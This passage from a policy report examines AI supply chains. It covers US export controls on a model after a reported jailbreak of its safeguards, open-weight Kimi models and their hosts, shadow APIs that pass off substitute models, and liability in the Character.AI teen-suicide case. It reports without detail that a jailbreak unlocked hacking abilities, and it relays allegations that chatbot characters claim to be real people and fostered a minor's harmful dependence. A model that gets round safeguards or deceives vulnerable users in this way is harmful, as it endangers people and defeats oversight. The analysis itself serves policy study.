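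David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks as saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export control was a reluctant last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

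If Sacks was right, Anthropic could end the order by repairing the safeguards, but if the official who spoke to Axios was right, it could only wait. Sacks's explanation fits events somewhat better, because the controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

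Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is persuasive about what Amazon demonstrated. It is less informative about what a better jailbreak might have released, because Anthropic itself considers the model behind Fable 5's safeguards better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. However, no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of these abilities. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings that outsiders could weigh against this evidence.

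### How export control applies to a model

American export law requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control chip exports to China, usually for specific customers, but never as broadly as in the June 2026 order.

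If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa could need a licence to work on a controlled technology in California, while a Canadian with permanent US residence would not.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give a factual basis for worrying that those services might use them, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify controls on every foreigner in every country.

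It was also unclear what the controlled item was. Rozenshtein considers three candidates.

| Controlled item | Whom the control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Few, but customers who use an API never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | The letter named whole models and no particular outputs |
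| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside export control |

Model weights are the easiest item to control legally, but a rule limited to them would not have affected ordinary foreign customers. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule might also have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

The government needed one of the broader theories to cut off customers. The theory that export law controls a model's outputs comes closest to the government's stated worry, because the law defines technology as information needed to develop or use certain items, and working attack code might qualify. But controlling dangerous answers justifies banning all foreign use only if the classifiers can't reliably stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

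The access theory conflicts with the government's earlier positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely was not an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not already cover it.

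Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access might eventually give away much of the technology. A foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But export regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though skilled engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that risk does not make handing over compiled software a release of its source code, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make an answer from Fable 5 a release of the model.

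Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but the objections to the access theory seem stronger because they come largely from BIS's own rules and opinions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little reason to decide the question.

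### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US government had already tried to control models through a general rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly restricted chip exports, but it also added the weights of closed models above a compute threshold to the export control list, so a developer would have needed permission to send them to certain places abroad. The rule did not treat a foreign customer's use of an API as an export of the model.

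In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". So when the Commerce Department wanted to act against Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no working category for advanced models. It instead sent a letter that covered far fewer models than the 2025 rule but restricted much more of what people could do with them.

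The 2025 rule had the same weaknesses as other compute thresholds, and it would not have stopped anyone from jailbreaking Fable 5 over the internet. But any developer could have checked its own model against the published threshold, whereas in June 2026 a developer could learn that its model was covered only by receiving a letter.

### Clouds, resellers and applications

The order was addressed only to Anthropic, although many customers used Fable 5 through other companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it through its Bedrock service and through a version of Anthropic's own platform (AWS, 2026). Google's cloud had sold it since the day of its release (Gerstenhaber, 2026, in *Claude Fable 5*), and Microsoft's GitHub offered it in Copilot, an assistant for programmers.

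Amazon told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's outage tracker, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Another tracker, Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), dates the notice to 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on 12 June, citing Anthropic's announcement. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to restore the model on Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry, so customers there had evidently lost it too.

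Resellers had even less information than the cloud providers. Vercel, which sells access to models from several developers through a single gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know if or when access would return (Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). It said it was complying with the government's directive, although the letter was addressed to Anthropic. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was working again on Bedrock by 1 July.

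Software that called Fable 5 through Anthropic's platform received an error, and Anthropic told application builders to switch to its other models (9to5Mac). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also advised companies to look for less obvious connections, such as automated agents, backup settings that might still select Fable 5, and vendors that might still send it requests. A company could give a foreign employee access to a controlled model through a sales tool without knowing which model the tool used.

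Cutting off only foreign nationals would have been much harder. Suppose an American insurer uses claims software from a vendor that buys Fable 5 from a reseller, which gets it from Amazon. Three of the insurer's 200 claims handlers are foreign nationals. Only the insurer knows this, so either it blocks them itself or the information has to pass through the vendor, the reseller and Amazon to reach Anthropic. Neither was likely to happen in 90 minutes on a Friday evening.

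Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. This could help it screen its account holders, but not the insurer's employees. A wider system of checks would also require many companies to collect nationality data they have no other use for.

The accountability gap was small in this case because Anthropic had kept its weights private and the hosts cooperated. The government could reach Anthropic, which could change the safeguards and have the model withdrawn almost everywhere. At first, Anthropic lacked a clear account of the problem because the letter specified what to stop but not what to fix. Amazon, one of the hosts, gave the original warning, but even under the FRONTIER Act it would have no duty to report such a discovery.

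### What naming a model achieves

Naming a model lets a government act quickly. Nobody had to count training operations, calculate a company's spending or decide whether a modification was significant, and Anthropic could not argue that Fable 5 fell outside an order that named it. A government can also use such an order to respond to a weakness that appears only after release, which a test or threshold designed in advance may miss.

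Because the order named specific models, it also left similar ones unrestricted. Anthropic's apps moved Fable 5 users to Opus 4.8 or another default model. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those abilities were the danger, the order moved customers from one dangerous model to another. It made sense only if the government feared that a better jailbreak might unlock greater abilities.

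Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes two tests a government can apply to a model, either how much it adds to what adversaries can already do with other tools or how capable it is by itself. Published criteria would have settled which test applied. Anthropic argued on the basis of the first, and its main evidence was the comparison with weaker models. Lutnick did not say in his letter which test Commerce was using, so other developers could not tell whether their own models might be restricted next.

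An order that names version 5 also does not cover version 5.1. The department can send another letter, but it has to notice each new version and judge it separately. Anthropic handles successors through its own "Covered Model" category. In September AWS (2026) announced that Fable 5.1 was in this category, which carries extra rules on data retention, safety review and access. The rules apply wherever a customer buys the model, much as a legal duty might, but Anthropic decides which models to include and can change that decision.

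Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary category of its list once it has identified the technical features that concern it. The best use of a letter naming a model seems to be to stop an urgent danger for a few weeks while officials write a rule for all models like it. The June letter had no expiry date, and the pending FRONTIER Act would at least put time limits on emergency orders.

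### Reactions and later use of the power

Supporters of the order argued mainly that it was urgent. Sacks said that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release as soon as Anthropic fixed it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic earlier that year over military uses of its models. His comment made it harder to believe that safety was the only motive, especially as the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

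*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) is more sympathetic to the order. It argues that the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern or might be disproportionate, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Europeans still lost access, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU had been offered Mythos only days earlier, in early June, after weeks of negotiation. Chatham House judged the changes of policy bad for security because they shut out foreign defenders and safety institutes that could have helped to test the models.

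RUSI, a British defence research institute, objects most to criteria that outsiders cannot see. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the American approach with the published powers of the EU's AI Office. RUSI expects each developer to negotiate separately with the US government, which would make companies easier to pressure, and expects other countries to rely more on open-weight models. The last prediction is plausible because the US government cannot switch off downloaded copies.

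Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* concludes that such ad hoc decisions show the need for a stable regulatory system. It quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser and co-author of the proposal to regulate frontier companies, who called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on chip sales to China. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute.

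At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order as the result of the government's own risk assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

The order also put pressure on other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the 2 June order. BIS does not publish its "is informed" letters,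 so the public may not find out if it uses them against another model.

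## Kimi: downloadable models that other companies host, modify and resell

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 off the market with one letter because Anthropic held the weights. A similar letter would have much less effect on the Kimi models, because Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, lets anyone download them. American companies host the models, resell access to them and build new models from them.

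### What Moonshot releases and who runs it

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and kept it exclusive for eleven days before releasing the weights. It followed the same pattern with K3.1 Pro in October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training after pretraining. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time.

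K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on launch day, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Stronger closed models have come out since. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculated from the same firm's scores that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

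Open models may be more than three months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, put them 4 to 6 months behind closed models on tests with published questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests. One likely reason for the difference is that published questions end up in training data. On either estimate, a government that restricts only closed models gains months rather than years before open models match them. This makes the problem of dangerous models behind the frontier, which Ball and Ramakrishnan left open, more pressing.

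Few people can run K3 themselves. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, so running it takes at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most customers therefore go through a host. Amazon and Microsoft both added the older Kimi K2.5 to their cloud services in February 2026 (AWS, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*; Savage, 2026, *Kimi-K2.5 Now in Microsoft Foundry*). When the K3 weights came out, seven providers were already selling access through the reseller OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

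The company that sells access is often not the one that runs the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes how Microsoft handles customers' identity and billing while a smaller company, Fireworks, runs K3. In its terms for *FW-Kimi-K3*, Microsoft warns customers that this is a non-Microsoft product and that their data will leave Microsoft's systems. Vercel's *Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Fast with ZDR and US-based providers* describes a gateway that automatically chooses among several hosts and switches if one fails.

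| How a customer gets Kimi | Who sells access | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Amazon Bedrock (K2.5) | Amazon | Amazon |
| Microsoft Foundry (K3) | Microsoft | Fireworks |
| Vercel's gateway (K3) | Vercel | Baseten, Fireworks or another host |
| Download | Nobody | The customer |

A Vercel customer who gets a bad answer may therefore have to find out which host produced it before anyone can look for the cause.

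### The licence

Moonshot's terms have become stricter as its models have improved. The Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 let anyone use, change and sell the model. A company had to display the name "Kimi K2" only if its product had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The K3 licence, which Moonshot publishes with the weights, keeps this rule with the new name and adds one for hosts. If a company sells access to models as a service, and it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

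Companies that use K3 internally or only relay requests to someone else's servers need no agreement. The licence also has little to do with safety, since it requires users to obey the law and disclaims all warranties but lists no forbidden uses. The clause for hosts probably disqualifies K3 from the EU's open-source exemption, because the Commission does not accept licences that require larger companies to get separate permission.

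Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that the same clause makes American hosts easier to regulate. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, had doubted whether courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction, and the Commerce Department has a little-used power to block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries. Sanctions on Moonshot would also make the contracts illegal.

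This argument is convincing for large hosts, and Interconnected says the $20 million limit is so low that almost every cloud platform exceeds it. But the government's power covers business with Moonshot, not the model itself. An American manufacturer that runs K3 on its own machines has no contract with Moonshot for the government to block.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a version, see how customers use it and repair it for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Moonshot can do the same on its own servers, but it depends on other companies' cooperation for the copies they host.

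Deleting K3 from Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open weights, would not withdraw it, because the licence lets anyone with a copy publish it elsewhere. The licence also has no clause letting Moonshot cancel it at will.

Moonshot doesn't see the requests that customers send to other companies' servers. Suppose a hospital's software runs K3 on a host's servers, and the model starts recommending the wrong doses. Moonshot might see neither the complaints, which go to the hospital, nor the requests, which go to the host.

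If Moonshot does learn of a fault, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro. That precaution suits an open-weight model better than a filter, because every copy of the weights has the same gap in knowledge. But it did not change the copies of K3 that people had downloaded since July, and it does not stop anyone from training the new model further to fill the gap. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that developers can run and change the system without Moonshot's involvement.

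Moonshot released the weights of each of the two models less than two weeks after it first offered access to the model. Until then, outside users could find faults while the company could still withdraw the model completely. A law on open weights could require a longer interval, perhaps two or three months for the most capable models, and make the developer report what it found. The delay would cost less than a ban on release, since the developer could sell API access in the meantime. The delay would not reveal faults that appear only after someone modifies the model.

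### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5.

Cursor had good commercial reasons to build on an open model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* explains that the company buys models from OpenAI and Anthropic while competing with both, which limits its freedom to set prices. Cursor's Composer 2 cost users a tenth as much per input token as Claude Opus 4.6.

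In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so the missing name does not prove that Cursor broke the licence. But the omission left customers unaware that a company in Beijing had trained the original model, which matters to anyone who wants to check the model for inherited faults.

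The case also gives the EU's one-third rule a real modifier to apply to. eWeek reports an estimate from Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, that K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute. If B is the compute behind K2.5 and A is what Cursor added, then:

B = ¼ × (A + B), so A = 3B

A modifier becomes a provider when it adds more than a third of B. Cursor added about three times B, or nine times the amount needed. Robinson's figure is approximate, but the result would change only if Cursor's own training made up a quarter or less of the total, and Cursor put its share at three quarters. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is very probably the model's provider there.

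Cursor did more of the training itself for Composer 2.5, which it released in May. It starts from the same Kimi model, but Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%. By that figure, Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model, and 17 times the threshold.

Composer 2 may also fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the active size of these models as 32 billion parameters, and Savage mentions 15 trillion additional tokens in K2.5's pretraining. By the usual formula, those tokens took:

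6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The estimate for the base is low because it leaves out the training of the original K2, but the result also depends on Robinson's figure of a quarter, which is rounded.

Under those rules, Cursor would have to assess Moonshot's part of the training as well as its own, and Moonshot publishes little that would help. NVIDIA, which also offers K3, notes that Moonshot's documentation does not disclose the specific pretraining datasets or how the company collected them. Cursor might get more information through its partnership, but a modifier that had only downloaded the weights would have no contract under which to request it.

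### Families of models

Many Cursor users look closely at its products, but most modified models get far less attention. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) gathered the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each to its parent model where the uploader had named one.

IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants across five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantised, meaning compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18 had children of their own. Many model families are similarly broad and shallow, but some chains run to nearly 40 generations.

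Long chains matter less for use than you would expect from those numbers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models at least two steps removed from an original accounted for 7% of downloads. That is still a lot of use by people who may never have heard of the company that trained the original.

Licences often change when someone modifies a model and republishes it. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs, each made up of a model and one derived from it, and found different licences in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include its terms. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those restrictions.

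If every generation had the same independent 15% chance of a licence change, only 44% of licences would be unchanged after five generations. Real model families are less regular, but the calculation shows why a developer cannot count on a licence to pass safety conditions on to people it has never dealt with. Even so, developers seem to be relying on licences more. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models whose licences include acceptable-use policies were taking a growing share of downloads from those with fully open licences.

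Derivatives also come with less documentation. Their model cards, the pages that describe a model's uses and limits, are on average about half as long as their parents' cards. About 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. A third of all the models have no card.

Records of which model was built from which are incomplete. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face by July 2026 and cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there have no parent listed. Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights or its answers. These could help a regulator, but a false match would mean accusing an innocent developer, and *modelDNA* treats that as worse than missing a real match.

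A model's ancestry matters for safety because fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their base models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attacks developed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned versions than attacks developed against unrelated models. Someone who finds a serious flaw in K3 would want to warn everyone who has built on it, but nobody has a complete list of those developers.

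Applications are even harder to trace. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 124,278 chains from a training dataset through a model to a finished application. Among models labelled with a common permissive licence, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Even when a model came with complete notices, only 5.75% of applications kept them.

A copyright notice may be the only thing in an application that identifies the model inside, although omitting it harms nobody by itself. These figures suggest that Cursor's silence about Kimi was fairly ordinary. China requires applications to display their model's name and filing number, which addresses the problem more directly than a licence can, at least for services offered to the public there.

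### Unofficial resellers of closed models

Closed models also reach customers through sellers that the developer never approved. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated services it calls shadow APIs. These services claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 where the developer does not offer it, and they do not say where their access comes from.

The auditors began with code published alongside papers from two 2024 research conferences, then searched for other projects that used the same services. They found 17 services, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Four services had closed by the time the audit came out.

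The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services. They asked each model a set of questions and used software to compare the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In another three, the advertised model did match best, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official version. On two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

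To measure how often the method was wrong, the researchers set up six services, three honest and three that secretly supplied a different model. The software wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest services on average, so error is unlikely to explain 11 failures.

Four of the 11, however, do not look like fraud, because the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which a seller trying to save money would have little reason to supply. The sample covers only three services, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend the results to the other 14.

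A service that passed the identity test could still perform badly. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. The audit could not establish why the scores differed.

Suppose a clinic buys "GPT-5" from one of these services and gets dangerous advice. It may complain to OpenAI, which has no record of the clinic and may not have trained the model that answered. The seller probably knows which model answered, but the clinic may not know the seller's name, and the service may close before a regulator finds it. A duty on resellers, like the one in the failed Texas bill, would only work on resellers the state can identify.

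### Making hosts identify their customers

One response is to make cloud and hosting companies check who their customers are, much as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

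The proposal applied to services that let customers run software of their choice. That would include renting processors to a company that runs its own copy of K3. It would probably not include selling access to K3 through an API, because there the host has already chosen the software. A rule meant for companies that host Kimi would have to mention them specifically.

Identity checks would mainly help after something had gone wrong. If someone used a hosted copy of K3 to attack a power company, investigators could ask the host for the customer's name. A host could also stop banned customers from opening new accounts.

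The cost of identity checks would fall hardest on hosts with many small customers. K3 usually costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a student who sent a million tokens and received 200,000 would pay $6. If an identity check cost $2, it would take a third of that revenue. Large clouds already collect billing details and could spread the cost across many services, so the rule might also push customers towards them.

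The privacy objection is more serious. A host would have identity documents alongside people's questions about their health, work and politics, and a thief who broke in could take both. Many businesses don't want hosts to keep their data, and Vercel advertises that customers can use K3 on those terms. If a host kept identity records but no other customer data, it could tell investigators who had access to the model but not what they had done with it.

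One company may also know who the customer is while another processes the requests, as with Microsoft and Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry. A rule would have to specify which company does the checking and when the other must ask for the result. Otherwise, each could reasonably assume the other was responsible.

Even a well-drafted rule would reach only part of the market. The unofficial resellers buy access under their own accounts, so a check by the developer or host would identify the reseller but not its customers, a limit Cobbe and colleagues also saw. Someone who runs K3 on their own machines has no host to check them. American rules would not bind hosts in other countries, and those hosts may not need American chips, since TechNode reports that Huawei has announced its processors can run K3.1 Pro.

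A rule would be easier to defend if it required identification only from customers who rent enough processors to run or retrain a model the size of K3. There are far fewer of them, they spend enough to make the cost of a check trivial, and they can alter the model. People who only buy answers through an API could remain anonymous. Hosts would still need to watch for serious misuse by these users and close their accounts, which they can do without knowing anyone's name.

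## Garcia v. Character Technologies: liability along the supply chain

Legislators require audits, filings and identity checks to prevent harm, while liability law lets injured people sue for compensation afterwards. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had been using the app before his suicide.

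### The death and the defendants

The main public record of the case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a May ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the complaint is true, the ruling sets out the facts as Garcia alleged them, and no court ever tested those allegations.

According to the complaint, Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. Its users talk to characters, many of which insist that they are real people when asked. Setzer mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and was addicted within a couple of months. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024, he fatally injured himself moments after a last exchange with one of the characters.

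Google's involvement began earlier, when the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked on a language model called LaMDA as Google engineers. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that November they left to found Character Technologies. The company became a Google Cloud customer in May 2023. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company", which would give any claimant a reason to sue Google too.

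### What the judge decided

Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim for intentionally causing Garcia emotional distress.

The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had not explained why words put together by a language model are speech, and she was not prepared to rule at that stage that they are.

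They also argued that the app was a service. Florida applies strict liability only to products. Under strict liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products. Conway therefore allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, and not the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because the mannerisms also consist of words, and the same training produces both the style and the content of a reply.

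### When a supplier counts as the maker of a component

Product liability law often lets a victim sue the maker of a part as well as the maker of the finished product. If a car crashes because its brakes were faulty, the brake manufacturer may have been the only company able to find the fault. Under Florida law, a claimant can hold a component maker liable in two ways:

- by proving that the component was itself defective and caused the harm; or
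- by proving that the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, that this made the product defective, and that the defect caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI, and had helped integrate its technology into the app. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. After the ruling, a Google spokesman said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

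The ruling also limits this kind of claim. If Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. Conway cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker, and the court found that this was not substantial participation in integrating them. Garcia's case was stronger because she alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. But Conway treated the processors as evidence that Google had helped to integrate its own models, so a cloud company that rented out processors and supplied no model would be much harder to sue as a component maker.

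A developer that sells API access supplies a component. But if it sells the same access to everyone and takes no part in designing the apps, a claimant would have to prove that the model itself was defective. A model that works well in an office assistant may be a poor choice for a children's companion, and choosing it could be entirely the app builder's fault.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Garcia had to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Routine services that a company offers to everyone do not count as such help, which protects most hosts and resellers. The alleged evidence of Google's knowledge came from its employees' research into the dangers of its models. A supplier that never studied its model would be harder to sue for aiding and abetting. Strict liability does not depend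 on what a supplier knew, so it gives suppliers less reason to avoid such research.

None of these questions reached a trial. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreement as "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The earlier ruling shows that a well-drafted complaint against a technology supplier can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that the supplier would lose at trial. The suits that several US states brought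 against OpenAI in 2026 may produce a firmer answer.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles by statute that software is a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Each member state must pass its own law to implement the new rules. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

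The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states in its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, that software is a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's reply resembles information but comes from running software, so courts may have to draw a line much like Conway's.

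Liability is strict, and it covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

1. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
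2. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court also presumes a defect.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals add that the claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works.

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In a case like Garcia's, the first rule could help a parent obtain internal safety research. But the directive does not set rules for getting evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, so a claimant has good reason to sue several companies in the supply chain at once.

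### A fine-tuned model inside an app

Suppose a French company sells an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The app's model comes from a Polish start-up, which fine-tuned open weights from a commercial developer in the United States. The app tells a patient to take twice the safe dose, and she ends up in hospital.

| Party | Why the patient could sue | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
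| App company | It made the finished product and is liable for defective parts it built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
| Start-up | It made a component, the fine-tuned model | The app's design or the app company's instructions caused the defect |
| Developer | It made the original model, if the defect was already there | The defect arose after the weights left its control |
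| App store | It appeared to be the seller and failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month | It named one in time |

Because the developer is outside the EU, the patient could also sue the model's importer, which may be the start-up itself. She could sue the developer's authorised representative too, if it had appointed one, but the EU AI Act does not require a representative for many open-source models.

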